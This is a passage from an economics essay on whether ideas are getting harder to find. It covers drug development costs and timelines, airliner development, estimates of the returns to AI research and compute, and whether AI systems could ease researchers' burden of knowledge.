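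Counting approvals gives a cure and a slight improvement equal weight, and an FDA approval today is not equivalent to one in the 1960s. Bloom and colleagues avoid the first problem by measuring years of life saved per clinical trial. That measure also fell, but more slowly, halving about every 14 years.

Scannell thinks the most important cause is the success of earlier research. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper and works as well as before. Over 90% of American prescriptions are now for such generic drugs, up from about a third in 1994. A new drug has to beat them to be worth its price. Scannell and colleagues compared this to writing pop songs when everyone can have the Beatles' records for free and nobody tires of them. Companies discovered and launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970, and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. Good generics push research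 towards diseases that lack them, such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

The other main cause Scannell gives is that companies have moved from better research methods to worse ones. Doctors in the 1950s could try out drugs on patients in ways that would now be horrifying but were probably very informative. The best laboratory tests also became commercially useless once researchers had used them to find the good drugs for a disease. For the diseases that remain, no animal or cell test reliably predicts what will happen in a person.

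For example, suppose one in a hundred candidate drugs would work in patients. A good laboratory test passes 90% of the drugs that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't, so about one in 12 of the drugs that pass succeeds in human trials. A poor test passes 60% of the drugs that would work and 40% of those that wouldn't, so only about one in 67 succeeds. Screening ten times as many candidates with the poor test produces ten times as many trials, which are expensive, without improving the odds in each one. Companies did get much better at screening, and the price of reading DNA, for instance, fell faster than the price of computing, but on Scannell's account worse tests cancelled the gain.

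### Since 2010

The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010 and partly reversed. Darrow and colleagues report that the FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year in the 2000s and 41 from 2010 to 2018. Projects also became less likely to fail at most stages, though still more likely to fail than in the 1990s. Scannell attributes the improvement largely to genetics, which lets researchers find patients who share a genetic fault and build good laboratory tests for it. This approach works best for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, so each new drug now has fewer eligible patients.

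It is less clear whether companies are trying new approaches. Pammolli and colleagues found that projects increasingly use new mechanisms of action (ways for a drug to affect the body). *The clinical trials puzzle* describes a "drug discovery winter" since 2001. It reports that trials tested only 339 new drugs between 2011 and 2020, compared with 768 during the Human Genome Project of 1990 to 2001, and that only about a quarter of the 339 acted on a protein that no earlier drug had targeted. The two studies give very different impressions of the same decade, though they count different things, since Pammolli and colleagues include projects that never reach human trials.

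Meanwhile, large drug companies' research spending rose from $87 billion in 2014 to $163 billion in 2023, not adjusted for inflation, according to figures published by the American think tank ITIF (2024). *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest firms, puts the cost at more than $3.5 billion per new drug and describes the recent trend as stabilisation. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts it at $879 million for 2000 to 2018. These estimates differ so much that only figures calculated by the same method throughout can show a trend.

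Sertkaya and colleagues estimate the direct cost of a successful drug at $173 million. Including the drugs that failed raises this to $516 million, and having money tied up for years before any sales adds another $364 million. Slow development is therefore one reason drugs cost so much to develop, but it can hardly explain a hundredfold rise in cost, because the total time has stayed near eight years since the 1980s.

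### Rules, diseases and trial size

Stricter rules surely lengthened development at some point. In 1962 Congress first required companies to prove that a new drug worked, normally with two good trials. But the data on trial times begin around 1980, so they can't show how much time this requirement added. Trial times have been flat since 1983, but they could have risen a lot in the two decades before.

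American rules explain little of the increase in development times since the 1990s, because the FDA has been asking for less evidence. Two or more main trials supported 81% of approvals in 1995–1997 and 53% in 2015–2017. Ward and colleagues attribute part of the increase in Britain to European regulators' growing demands, but they found no jump after the European Union tightened its trial rules in 2001.

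Companies also work on different diseases now. Drugs for cancer and immune disorders made up 9% of approvals before the 1992 fees law and 36% after 2012. Kaitin and DiMasi attributed part of the increase they found to a growing number of cancer and brain drugs, which spend a long time in trials. Drugs for rare diseases also take longer to develop, because companies struggle to find enough patients. Brown and colleagues estimate that a drug with official rare-disease status takes 1.5 years longer than an otherwise similar one. The share of approvals with that status rose from 18% in 1984–1995 to 41% in 2008–2018, which by itself would add about four months to the average (0.23 × 1.5 ≈ 0.35 years).

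Faster approval procedures may have hidden an increase in drug development times. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on early signs that a drug is likely to help, such as a shrinking tumour. Brown and colleagues associate accelerated approval with development times that are three years shorter. About 11% of drugs approved since 1992 have used it, which lowers the average by about four months. That would almost exactly offset the increase, though the calculation is crude because drugs that qualify may be easier to develop anyway. Darrow and colleagues, quoted in The Hospitalist, warn that nobody can know whether such programmes prevented an increase in development times.

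Better existing treatments should make trials larger, because they leave new drugs a smaller advantage to detect. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of that advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples the number. Yet the median number of patients studied per approval barely changed, from 774 in 1995–1997 to 816 in 2015–2017. Trials for common diseases may still have grown while the shift to rare diseases pulled the median down.

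### What is left for the burden of knowledge?

If researchers were slower because they had more to learn, the delay should appear mainly in the laboratory stage, before human trials. Pammolli and colleagues found only a slight lengthening there, too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest lengthening is in Phase III, where companies spend much of the time recruiting and following patients. Some of that time is spent waiting for a disease such as cancer to progress, which doesn't depend on how much the researchers know.

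The laboratory figures cover only the time after a project has begun, so they miss any extra years scientists spend learning before they have a drug to test. A heavier burden could also raise cost without adding time, because a company can hire ten specialists to do in a year what one generalist once did in a year. Scannell's explanation of the rising cost does not depend on the burden of knowledge. It would hold even if every new chemist could learn the whole field overnight, because the generics would still be cheap and the laboratory tests would still be poor. It is closer to fishing out, except that the easy diseases have run short while untried compounds and drug targets remain plentiful.

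More knowledge about a disease sometimes speeds up development. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs spent an average of 8.5 years in trials if their target was already established when trials began, and 11.5 years if it wasn't. Part of that gap is a statistical artifact, because no drug in the sample was approved before its target was established. If a drug entered trials before that date, its trials had to continue past it, and long trials are more likely to do that than short ones.

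Cancer drugs provide a comparison without that flaw. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared cancer drugs developed for patients with a particular biological marker to other cancer drugs. The drugs developed for patients with a marker spent a median of 59 months in trials, while the others spent 94. Companies may choose this strategy for their most promising drugs, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost three years. The gap also fits the Trikafta case, where the company already knew the protein and the patients well. Pammolli and colleagues also found that the time from patent to launch rose between the 1990s and the 2000s, then fell for drugs launched after 2010.

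### Airliners

Large airliners also depend on advanced engineering and need a regulator's approval, and their development dates are public. The table shows the time from launch, when Boeing commits to building a new model, to the first flight with paying passengers.

| Aircraft | Launch | First passenger service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | April 1966 | January 1970 | 3.8 years |
| Boeing 777 | October 1990 | June 1995 | 4.7 years |
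| Boeing 787 | April 2004 | October 2011 | 7.5 years |

Three aircraft from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the longest delay had fairly specific causes. Boeing built much of the 787 from carbon-fibre composites instead of aluminium, which was new for a large airliner. It also left far more of the design and manufacturing to suppliers, some of whom delivered late or incomplete sections. The composites may have given engineers more to learn, but the supplier problems look more like the difficulty of coordinating specialists, which Jones's model leaves out.

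Boeing's next large aircraft has taken longer to develop, though less of it is new. The company launched the 777X, an updated 777 with new wings and engines, in November 2013, and in October 2025 it postponed the first delivery to 2027. Regulators had become much more cautious about certifying Boeing's aircraft after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

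## Does AI research show the same signs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research looks like an exception to the claim that innovation has slowed, but a field can progress quickly even as its burden of knowledge grows. Bloom and colleagues found that computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades while the research effort behind them grew 18-fold. AI research teams have grown and total effort is rising steeply, but there is little evidence of later starts or slower development. Most of this evidence comes from years when people did nearly all the research themselves.

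### Young authors in a growing field

Checking whether AI researchers start later than they used to would require looking up a great many authors' ages, so *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, an Effective Altruism Forum analysis of AI papers, leaves age out. The remaining option is to use landmark papers, which people pick by hand.

AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current era of deep learning, had three authors: the graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, who was in his mid-sixties. The 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had eight authors, including an undergraduate intern. These cases show that young people can still do major work in AI, but they aren't evidence of a trend, since John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were in their late twenties when they proposed the 1956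 workshop that gave the field its name.

A fast-growing field will have many young discoverers whatever its burden of knowledge. If the number of researchers doubles every year and nobody leaves, half of them have less than a year's experience and three quarters have less than two. Most discoveries would then come from newcomers, even if veterans were just as likely to make one. Separating the effect of growth from that of the burden of knowledge would require a correction like the one Benjamin Jones made for the ageing American population, which needs researchers' birth dates.

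Many newcomers to AI are researchers from other fields rather than students. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed 3.7 million computer science authors and counted 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory. About 54% of the moves were into AI. The researchers most likely to move had published more than about 80% of their peers had.

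Lu and colleagues describe these people as mid-career and put the peak age for moving at 31.8. That figure is hard to interpret because their statistical model uses academic age, which normally means years since a first publication. Someone 31.8 years past a first paper would be well over 50. The number of moves is more informative. If so many established researchers could start publishing in AI without going back to university, a trained computer scientist can't need very long to reach the frontier, though we don't know how good their AI papers were.

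### Did deep learning reset what newcomers must know?

Deep learning probably did reduce what a newcomer had to learn, at least for a while. Before 2012, many computer vision researchers wrote rules by hand for picking out edges and shapes in pictures. A deep network learns these rules from examples, and much the same methods work for images, speech and text. A student who started in 2013 could skip many of the older techniques, much as young physicists in the 1920s could get by with less classical physics.

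However, AlexNet's central ideas were decades old. Lu and colleagues point out that neural networks had long been a minority pursuit, discarded by most of the field. Hinton had worked on them since the 1970s, and his students could ignore much of mainstream computer vision partly because he knew the neglected alternative. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis on AI, Hinton said that the best source of new ideas is well-advised graduate students, who "learn enough so that they're not just repeating history".

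There are signs that AI papers have since become harder to judge. Lu and colleagues collected 73,089 reviews of papers submitted to 45 venues, mostly computer science conferences, between 2017 and 2025. Reviewers rate how confident they are in their own judgement, and the average fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Confidence would fall in this way if reviewers knew a shrinking share of their field. But according to the thesis, submissions to leading conferences also grew from 1,000 a year to more than 10,000 in about five years. Organisers had to recruit inexperienced reviewers and had more trouble matching papers to experts, which would lower confidence even if judging a paper required no more knowledge than before.

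Lu and colleagues also tried to measure the supply of new ideas across 7.2 million computer science papers published since 1990. They treated each noun in the abstracts as an idea and counted it as new when it first appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, but faded each time. Each breakthrough also raised the number of ideas in circulation to a higher ceiling, but the number fell further below its ceiling after the Transformer than after AlexNet.

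This suggests that ideas get harder to find within each wave, while breakthroughs open new areas of research. It fits Maxwell Tabarrok's suggestion that new subfields can make up for falling returns in old ones. Lu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think each breakthrough draws so many people to one approach that it depletes the variety of ideas the next breakthrough would come from. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025.

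Counting new nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. It would miss "transformer", an old word that acquired a new meaning in computer science, but include every product name that catches on. Counts for the latest years are also unreliable, because a word first used in 2025 can't qualify until there are papers from 2026 to check. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion about large language models.

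### Larger teams

AI papers have more authors than they used to. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* examined 5,186 technical papers published up to 2023 in 12 long-standing journals and conferences, including the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and they rose faster in a second set of 1,422 prominent preprints from 2012 onwards. The analysis reports these trends as slopes on graphs, and its data on early papers have gaps. The search found only 48 old papers from NeurIPS, which began in 1987 and is now the largest machine learning conference.

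The analyst considered this decent evidence of a growing burden of knowledge. One reader objected that graduate students now have to publish more papers, and that collaborating helps them do so. The reader also suspected that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. The analyst conceded that cultural explanations were possible and said the evidence only slightly changed a belief based mainly on other fields.

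The author lists for leading AI systems have grown far more:

| Work | Year | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | 2020 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5, Google's family of models | 2025 | More than 3,000 |

The rows describe different kinds of work. The Transformer paper introduced a method, while the Gemini report describes a commercial product. The report's authors include people who ran the computers, prepared the data and tested the result, so its author list resembles that of a particle physics experiment. Training a model on many thousands of chips requires a large staff, even if each member could learn the whole subject.

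Expensive computing is therefore the main rival explanation for large teams in AI. It also gives newcomers a reason to struggle other than the burden of knowledge. According to the thesis, many people believe universities no longer have enough computing power and data to make real progress. A student who understands the frontier may still need a job at a large company to work on it.

### Returns of 0.5 and returns of 2

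In AI, research productivity is easier to study than researchers' ages or teams, because people can measure algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computing a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. If the newer method needs a quarter of the computing, efficiency has doubled twice.

The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive this number from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

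growth rate of efficiency = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of efficiency, I is the research effort in a given year, and θ is a constant. A larger β means progress gets harder more quickly as efficiency rises. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The returns to research are λ/β. When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

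Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, so their returns are 1/β. Their figures imply returns of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the US economy.

Suppose ten researchers work on each of two technologies, and nobody joins or leaves. The table sets efficiency at 1 after the first year and keeps λ at 1.

| Years of work | Cumulative effort | Efficiency with returns of 0.5 | Efficiency with returns of 2 |
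|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 researcher-years | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 16 |
| 8 | 80 | 2.8 | 64 |

Percentage growth slows in both cases, because each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as long as the last. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas are therefore getting harder to find in both. Absolute gains shrink with returns of 0.5: the team adds about 0.4 units of efficiency in the second year but only 0.2 a year between the fourth and the eighth. With returns of 2, they grow from 3 units in the second year to 12 a year over the same later period. The dividing line is 1, where each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year.

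Hiring also affects how fast efficiency grows. If cumulative effort doubles every year, efficiency grows by 41% a year with returns of 0.5 and quadruples each year with returns of 2.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis was an early attempt to apply Bloom and colleagues' method to machine learning. According to What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu compared the number of authors publishing in each area with progress on standard tests, including 56 measures of computer vision. The number of authors in computer vision grew about tenfold, but progress did not speed up, so progress per researcher fell. Language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items) showed the same pattern.

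That result is now mainly of historical interest. It covers a period before chatbots became products, and some of the tests score accuracy, so progress on them has to slow as scores approach 100%, however well the research is going.

Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI, used efficiency as their measure instead. They studied two areas of AI and two neighbouring areas of software: SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits.

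| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median estimate of returns | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

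The medians are all above 1, but the data behind them are thin. Erdil and colleagues had one figure for total progress in each field. They started with a range of plausible returns from about 0.03 to 37, then narrowed it using that figure and the growth in the number of authors. For SAT solvers, they inferred the two-year doubling time from the usual rate for Moore's Law and a study's remark that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

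Two measures of research productivity give different results for computer vision. Dividing the growth rates gives returns of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors rose by about 90% a year. Percentage progress per author therefore halved roughly every 13 months, compared with every ten years for chips. But computer vision also advanced very fast. Each doubling of efficiency took about 1.6 times as much research effort as the one before (2^(1/1.45) ≈ 1.6), compared with 1.15 times for chips and about ten times for the US economy. By this second measure, returns in computer vision are worse than in chips but much better than in the economy as a whole.

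Counting authors may exaggerate how fast research effort grew. Erdil and colleagues included only papers on both computer vision and deep learning, a combination that barely existed in 2012. They warn that such narrow measures grow quickly because they start from a low base. If they had counted everyone working on computer vision, measured effort would have grown more slowly and the returns would look higher.

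The data for the chess program Stockfish were far better, with 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. The measure of effort was the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed improvements. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives returns of 2.4. A full statistical analysis gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division works only when growth is steady, and much of Stockfish's progress came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Most estimates for AI rely on simple division or something close to it, so they could easily have errors as large.

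### Recent estimates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the latest figures for efficiency and effort at leading AI companies. Staff numbers at these companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. An older study found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

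Research effort grows about threefold a year if staff grow 2.5-fold and account for a third of spending, and computing grows 3.3-fold and accounts for the rest (2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3.0). A rough estimate of the returns to this effort depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses. Several of these estimates concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

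| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, another estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, an estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Some estimates of the gain are as high as 60-fold a year, which would imply returns of 3.7. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The computing needed in pretraining to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Newer methods have also improved the training that follows, when companies teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. An estimate that includes those gains will be higher, but it is harder to check because companies have published little about the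 computing they used since 2024.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives a range of three- to sixfold a year for efficiency gains. It attributes most of these gains to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. If this is right, the slump in new ideas that Lu and colleagues find after each breakthrough matters less for efficiency, because engineers can keep refining the existing design.

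The staff figures are also weak. Epoch AI warns that companies disclose staff numbers only occasionally, and that a number reported today may be months old. Not all employees do research. Epoch AI found that the growth in job openings at AI companies was concentrated in technical roles that help customers use the products. If the number of researchers grew more slowly than total staff, research effort grew less than threefold and the true returns are higher than in the table.

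### Why computing confuses the estimate

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly lead to a product. A researcher with ten times as much computing can test more ideas, and at a larger scale, so an analyst who counts only people will credit them with progress that came partly from more computing.

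Suppose that in one year a company doubles its research staff, triples its computing for experiments and triples its algorithmic efficiency. If research effort depends only on staff, the returns to research are about 1.6 (ln 3 / ln 2). If it depends only on computing, they are exactly 1. If it depends equally on both, effort grew 2.4-fold and the returns are about 1.2.

More years of data would help little if staff and computing kept growing together. Erdil and colleagues show that this problem is serious in Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy. Research effort and total factor productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 years of data contain about as much information as three independent years, so they could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. They don't claim that research is useless, but they say that anyone who believes it drives productivity needs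 other reasons to think so. Smoothly rising figures for AI have the same problem.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether companies can replace people with computing, or the reverse, when their relative prices change. In the main version of the analysis, they can do so easily. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the same data suggest that people and computing are strict complements, so adding more of one achieves nothing without more of the other. The data can't settle whether experiments have to grow in this way.

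Growth in computing can also make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. According to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, pretraining efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. So some improvements barely help small models but save a lot of computing on large ones. Suppose researchers invent a method that halves the computing needed at 2018's scale and cuts it to a twentieth at 2026's scale. As companies build larger models, the measured efficiency gain rises tenfold with no further invention. Some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be old ideas saving more computing as companies buy more chips.

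AI systems that help with research are another input that is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power companies use to run them for research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month. Leaving this input out could therefore soon distort any estimate that counts only people and experiments.

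### What a point on the Epoch index means

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a company needs to reach a given performance. To track performance itself, Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year from April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. In its later figures, which run to September 2026, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

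A rise in points can't be treated as a percentage gain, because Epoch could add 100 to every score without changing the order of the models or the distances between them. A model with 150 points now scores 20% higher than one with 125, but after that change it would score only 11% higher. Points per researcher therefore can't be meaningfully compared with Bloom and colleagues' figures for corn without a way to convert points into another measure.

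One way to convert points on the index uses effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply a gain of about 6.5 points whenever effective computing grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Doubling it adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15 (6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15). A constant number of points a year therefore corresponds to constant percentage growth in effective computing.

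Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chip performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending on chips rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies out to about 11-fold growth. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that should raise the index by about 15 points a year, and the index did rise at about that rate after April 2024.

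The agreement may be partly luck, since every number in the calculation is uncertain. The calculation also doesn't explain the slower rise before 2024. A rise of 8 points a year would need only a 3.4-fold annual increase in effective computing, but Genewein and colleagues describe the growth of the past decade as fairly steady. The faster rise began at roughly the same time as reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Training models to do this may have brought gains that the older relationship between computing and performance doesn't account for.

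The calculation also shows that the index is a poor measure of what researchers contribute on their own. If computing grows nearly fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, better algorithms account for a little under half of the progress (ln 3 / ln 11.25 ≈ 0.45). The rest comes from spending on chips and from improvements in the chips themselves.

### Faster progress at a rising price

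AI research closely resembles computer chip research in that performance grows exponentially while the effort behind it multiplies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

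If spending triples every year while the index rises by the same 15 points, each point costs three times as much as the year before. This overstates the rise in the cost of research, because companies also use their computers to serve a growing number of customers. But staff also grew two- to threefold a year, so progress per person probably fell even if the computing used to serve customers is excluded.

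The speed-up since 2024 still counts against the idea that AI progress is slowing. The US economy had no similar speed-up, and its growth fell as research effort rose. AI progress nearly doubled in speed, which also raised research productivity for a time. But with staff numbers growing 2.5-fold a year, they would nearly double in about eight months, returning progress per employee to where it started.

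Percentage progress per unit of effort has therefore almost certainly fallen in AI, and much faster than in chips. Much of that fall reflects rapid growth in effort, so the returns to research are a better guide to whether AI ideas have become unusually hard to find. Most estimates of these returns lie between 0.8 and 2, so AI research seems to have fairly ordinary diminishing returns, milder than in the economy as a whole but steeper than in chips.

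With returns of about 1, the pace of progress depends heavily on whether effort keeps growing. Three more years of tripling would take OpenAI's spending on computing from $50 billion in 2026 to $1.35 trillion in 2029, which is hard to imagine for one company. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that shortages of power or capital could limit the growth of computing. If research effort grew by 30% a year instead of tripling, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow by about 30% a year too, unless the returns improved.

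### From published method to product

Development time in AI is short and shows no sign of having lengthened. The table gives the time from a method's publication to an early commercial use or public release.

| Method | Published | Early use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads handwritten digits | 1989 | Bank cheque reader, June 1996 | About 7 years |
| AlexNet | December 2012 | Google's photo search, May 2013 | 5 months |
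| Translation with attention, a way to focus on the relevant words | September 2014 | Google Translate, September 2016 | 2 years |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google's web search, October 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
| Latent diffusion, a method for generating images | December 2021 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 8 months |

Five well-known successes can't establish a trend, and the lags depend on the start and end dates chosen. The Transformer's lag is almost five and a half years if it ends with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the count starts in 1986, when researchers popularised backpropagation, the procedure that trained AlexNet, the path to Google's photo search took 27 years. Medicine also has a long early stage followed by a much shorter final one, but its final stage takes eight years, compared with months or a few years in AI.

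AI companies can move quickly because software is cheap to copy and they have not needed the kind of regulatory approval a new drug requires. The company that develops a method often also owns the product that will use it. Google, for example, already had a search engine when its researchers invented the Transformer.

Testing accounts for part of the lag between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after doing safety work in between. If companies test more capable models for longer, the lag could grow even if researchers don't have more to learn.

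## Can AI systems lift the burden of knowledge from researchers?

The burden of knowledge exists because expertise dies with the person who has it, and the next person must learn it from the beginning. Training an AI model can be enormously expensive, but a company only has to do it once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. One model can also cover far more fields than one person. If AI systems can do research, or advise the people who do, they might remove much of the burden. But long experiments and a shortage of good ideas could still slow research down.

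### Copying expertise

In Benjamin Jones's theory, every new researcher has to be educated. If drug research takes 36 units of knowledge and each person can learn 12, as in the earlier example, a hundred teams of three require educating 300 people. An AI model that has learned all 36 units can work alone, and a hundred copies of it need only one training run. If the field grows to 72 units, people need teams of six, while a company can train one new model and copy it.

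Copying would therefore cut the cost of training each researcher, widen each one's expertise and remove one reason for working in teams. In the earlier numerical example where knowledge deepened faster than education, stopping the narrowing of expertise would raise growth from 1.07% to 1.6% a year. In the fishing-out example, it would leave growth unchanged because expertise wasn't narrowing.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) describes breadth as AI's main creative advantage over people. He cites a 2025 study by Ryan Hill and others, which found that researchers' papers and patents tend to have less impact the further the researchers move from their previous work. That penalty has grown since the 1970s. A model trained on most of what people have written might avoid it.

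Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem close to work that Soviet scientists had already done. A model trained on text could help a researcher like him if its training data included the Soviet papers. It would have helped less with the first microprocessor, because that depended on Federico Faggin's unwritten know-how.

Copies of an AI model may also be less useful than the same number of people, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of leading models from four companies, in which the correlation between any two models' errors in chemistry and physics was above 0.8. If even rival companies' models fail on the same questions, a thousand copies of one model may be closer to one very fast researcher than to a thousand different ones.

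Checking an AI system's answers can bring back part of the burden of knowledge. Jones, an economist, says he can chat with ChatGPT about quantum mechanics and seem to learn something, but mistakes outside his expertise are very hard to spot. If only a physicist can spot the mistakes, an economist who wants to rely on the answer still needs a physicist or an education in physics. AI saves researchers the most learning when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

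Removing the burden of knowledge entirely would have a limited effect if people still did the research. By the rough figures given earlier, shrinking science and engineering teams to their 1955 size would raise output per researcher about 1.8-fold, and undoing a century of increasingly late career starts would raise it about 1.4-fold. Together, these changes would raise it about 2.6-fold, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy fell 41-fold. To reverse the whole decline, AI would have to do much more than teach people faster or fill gaps in their knowledge.

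### The steps that stay slow

Suppose a project takes a year of thinking and then a year of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the experiments still take a year, so research only doubles in speed however clever the AI is.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds a model around this idea. In the model, research is a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines (microscopes as well as computers). The gain from AI depends on how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Laboratories can put the money AI saves them into the slow tasks, so the limits on the gain are higher than in the two-year example.

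The table applies Jones's formula. At the start, machines do half the tasks and account for a third of spending, and bottlenecks are as strong as Jones thinks is typical.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Speed-up if machines become ten times as productive | Speed-up if machines become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
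| 90% | 14 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | No limit |

Taking over more tasks matters much more than doing the same tasks extremely well. The table also rests on the optimistic assumption that every research machine improves. If AI can improve only half of the tasks that machines already do, the limit in the first row falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

Jones bases his estimate of how strong bottlenecks are on his 2019 work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They looked at how results varied with the people on a team rather than the machines, so the estimate may not apply to AI. Jones also argues from experience that statistical software does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics did not suddenly advance many times faster.

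That comparison favours his conclusion somewhat, because statistical software can do only statistics. An AI system that removes one bottleneck might also remove the next, and Jones's model allows for this. Small disagreements about how many tasks will remain then lead to very different forecasts. If machines take over 95% of people's tasks instead of 90%, the limit rises from 225 to 900.

The effect should therefore vary by field. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking or computing, than in drug development or particle physics. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well. But drug designers still have to find a compound that acts on the protein without doing harm, then take it through trials and review, which together last about eight years.

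AI could still increase the number of new drugs without shortening the trials. If it predicted what will work in patients better than laboratory tests do, fewer trials would fail, and the same budget would produce more drugs. Knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of such a prediction.

Fishing out would also remain. The table shows how much research speeds up at the moment AI improves. If each advance makes the next one harder, research then slows again as it progresses. Jones thinks the evidence on chips and the wider economy suggests that advances do get harder.

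### Three times as many papers

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported the most widely cited figures on whether scientists who use AI already discover more. The latest version of their study covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or about 0.75%.

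Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also led their first project an average of 1.37 years sooner. These figures measure output, citations and career progress, but not how much the scientists discovered, since one finding can be split into several papers.

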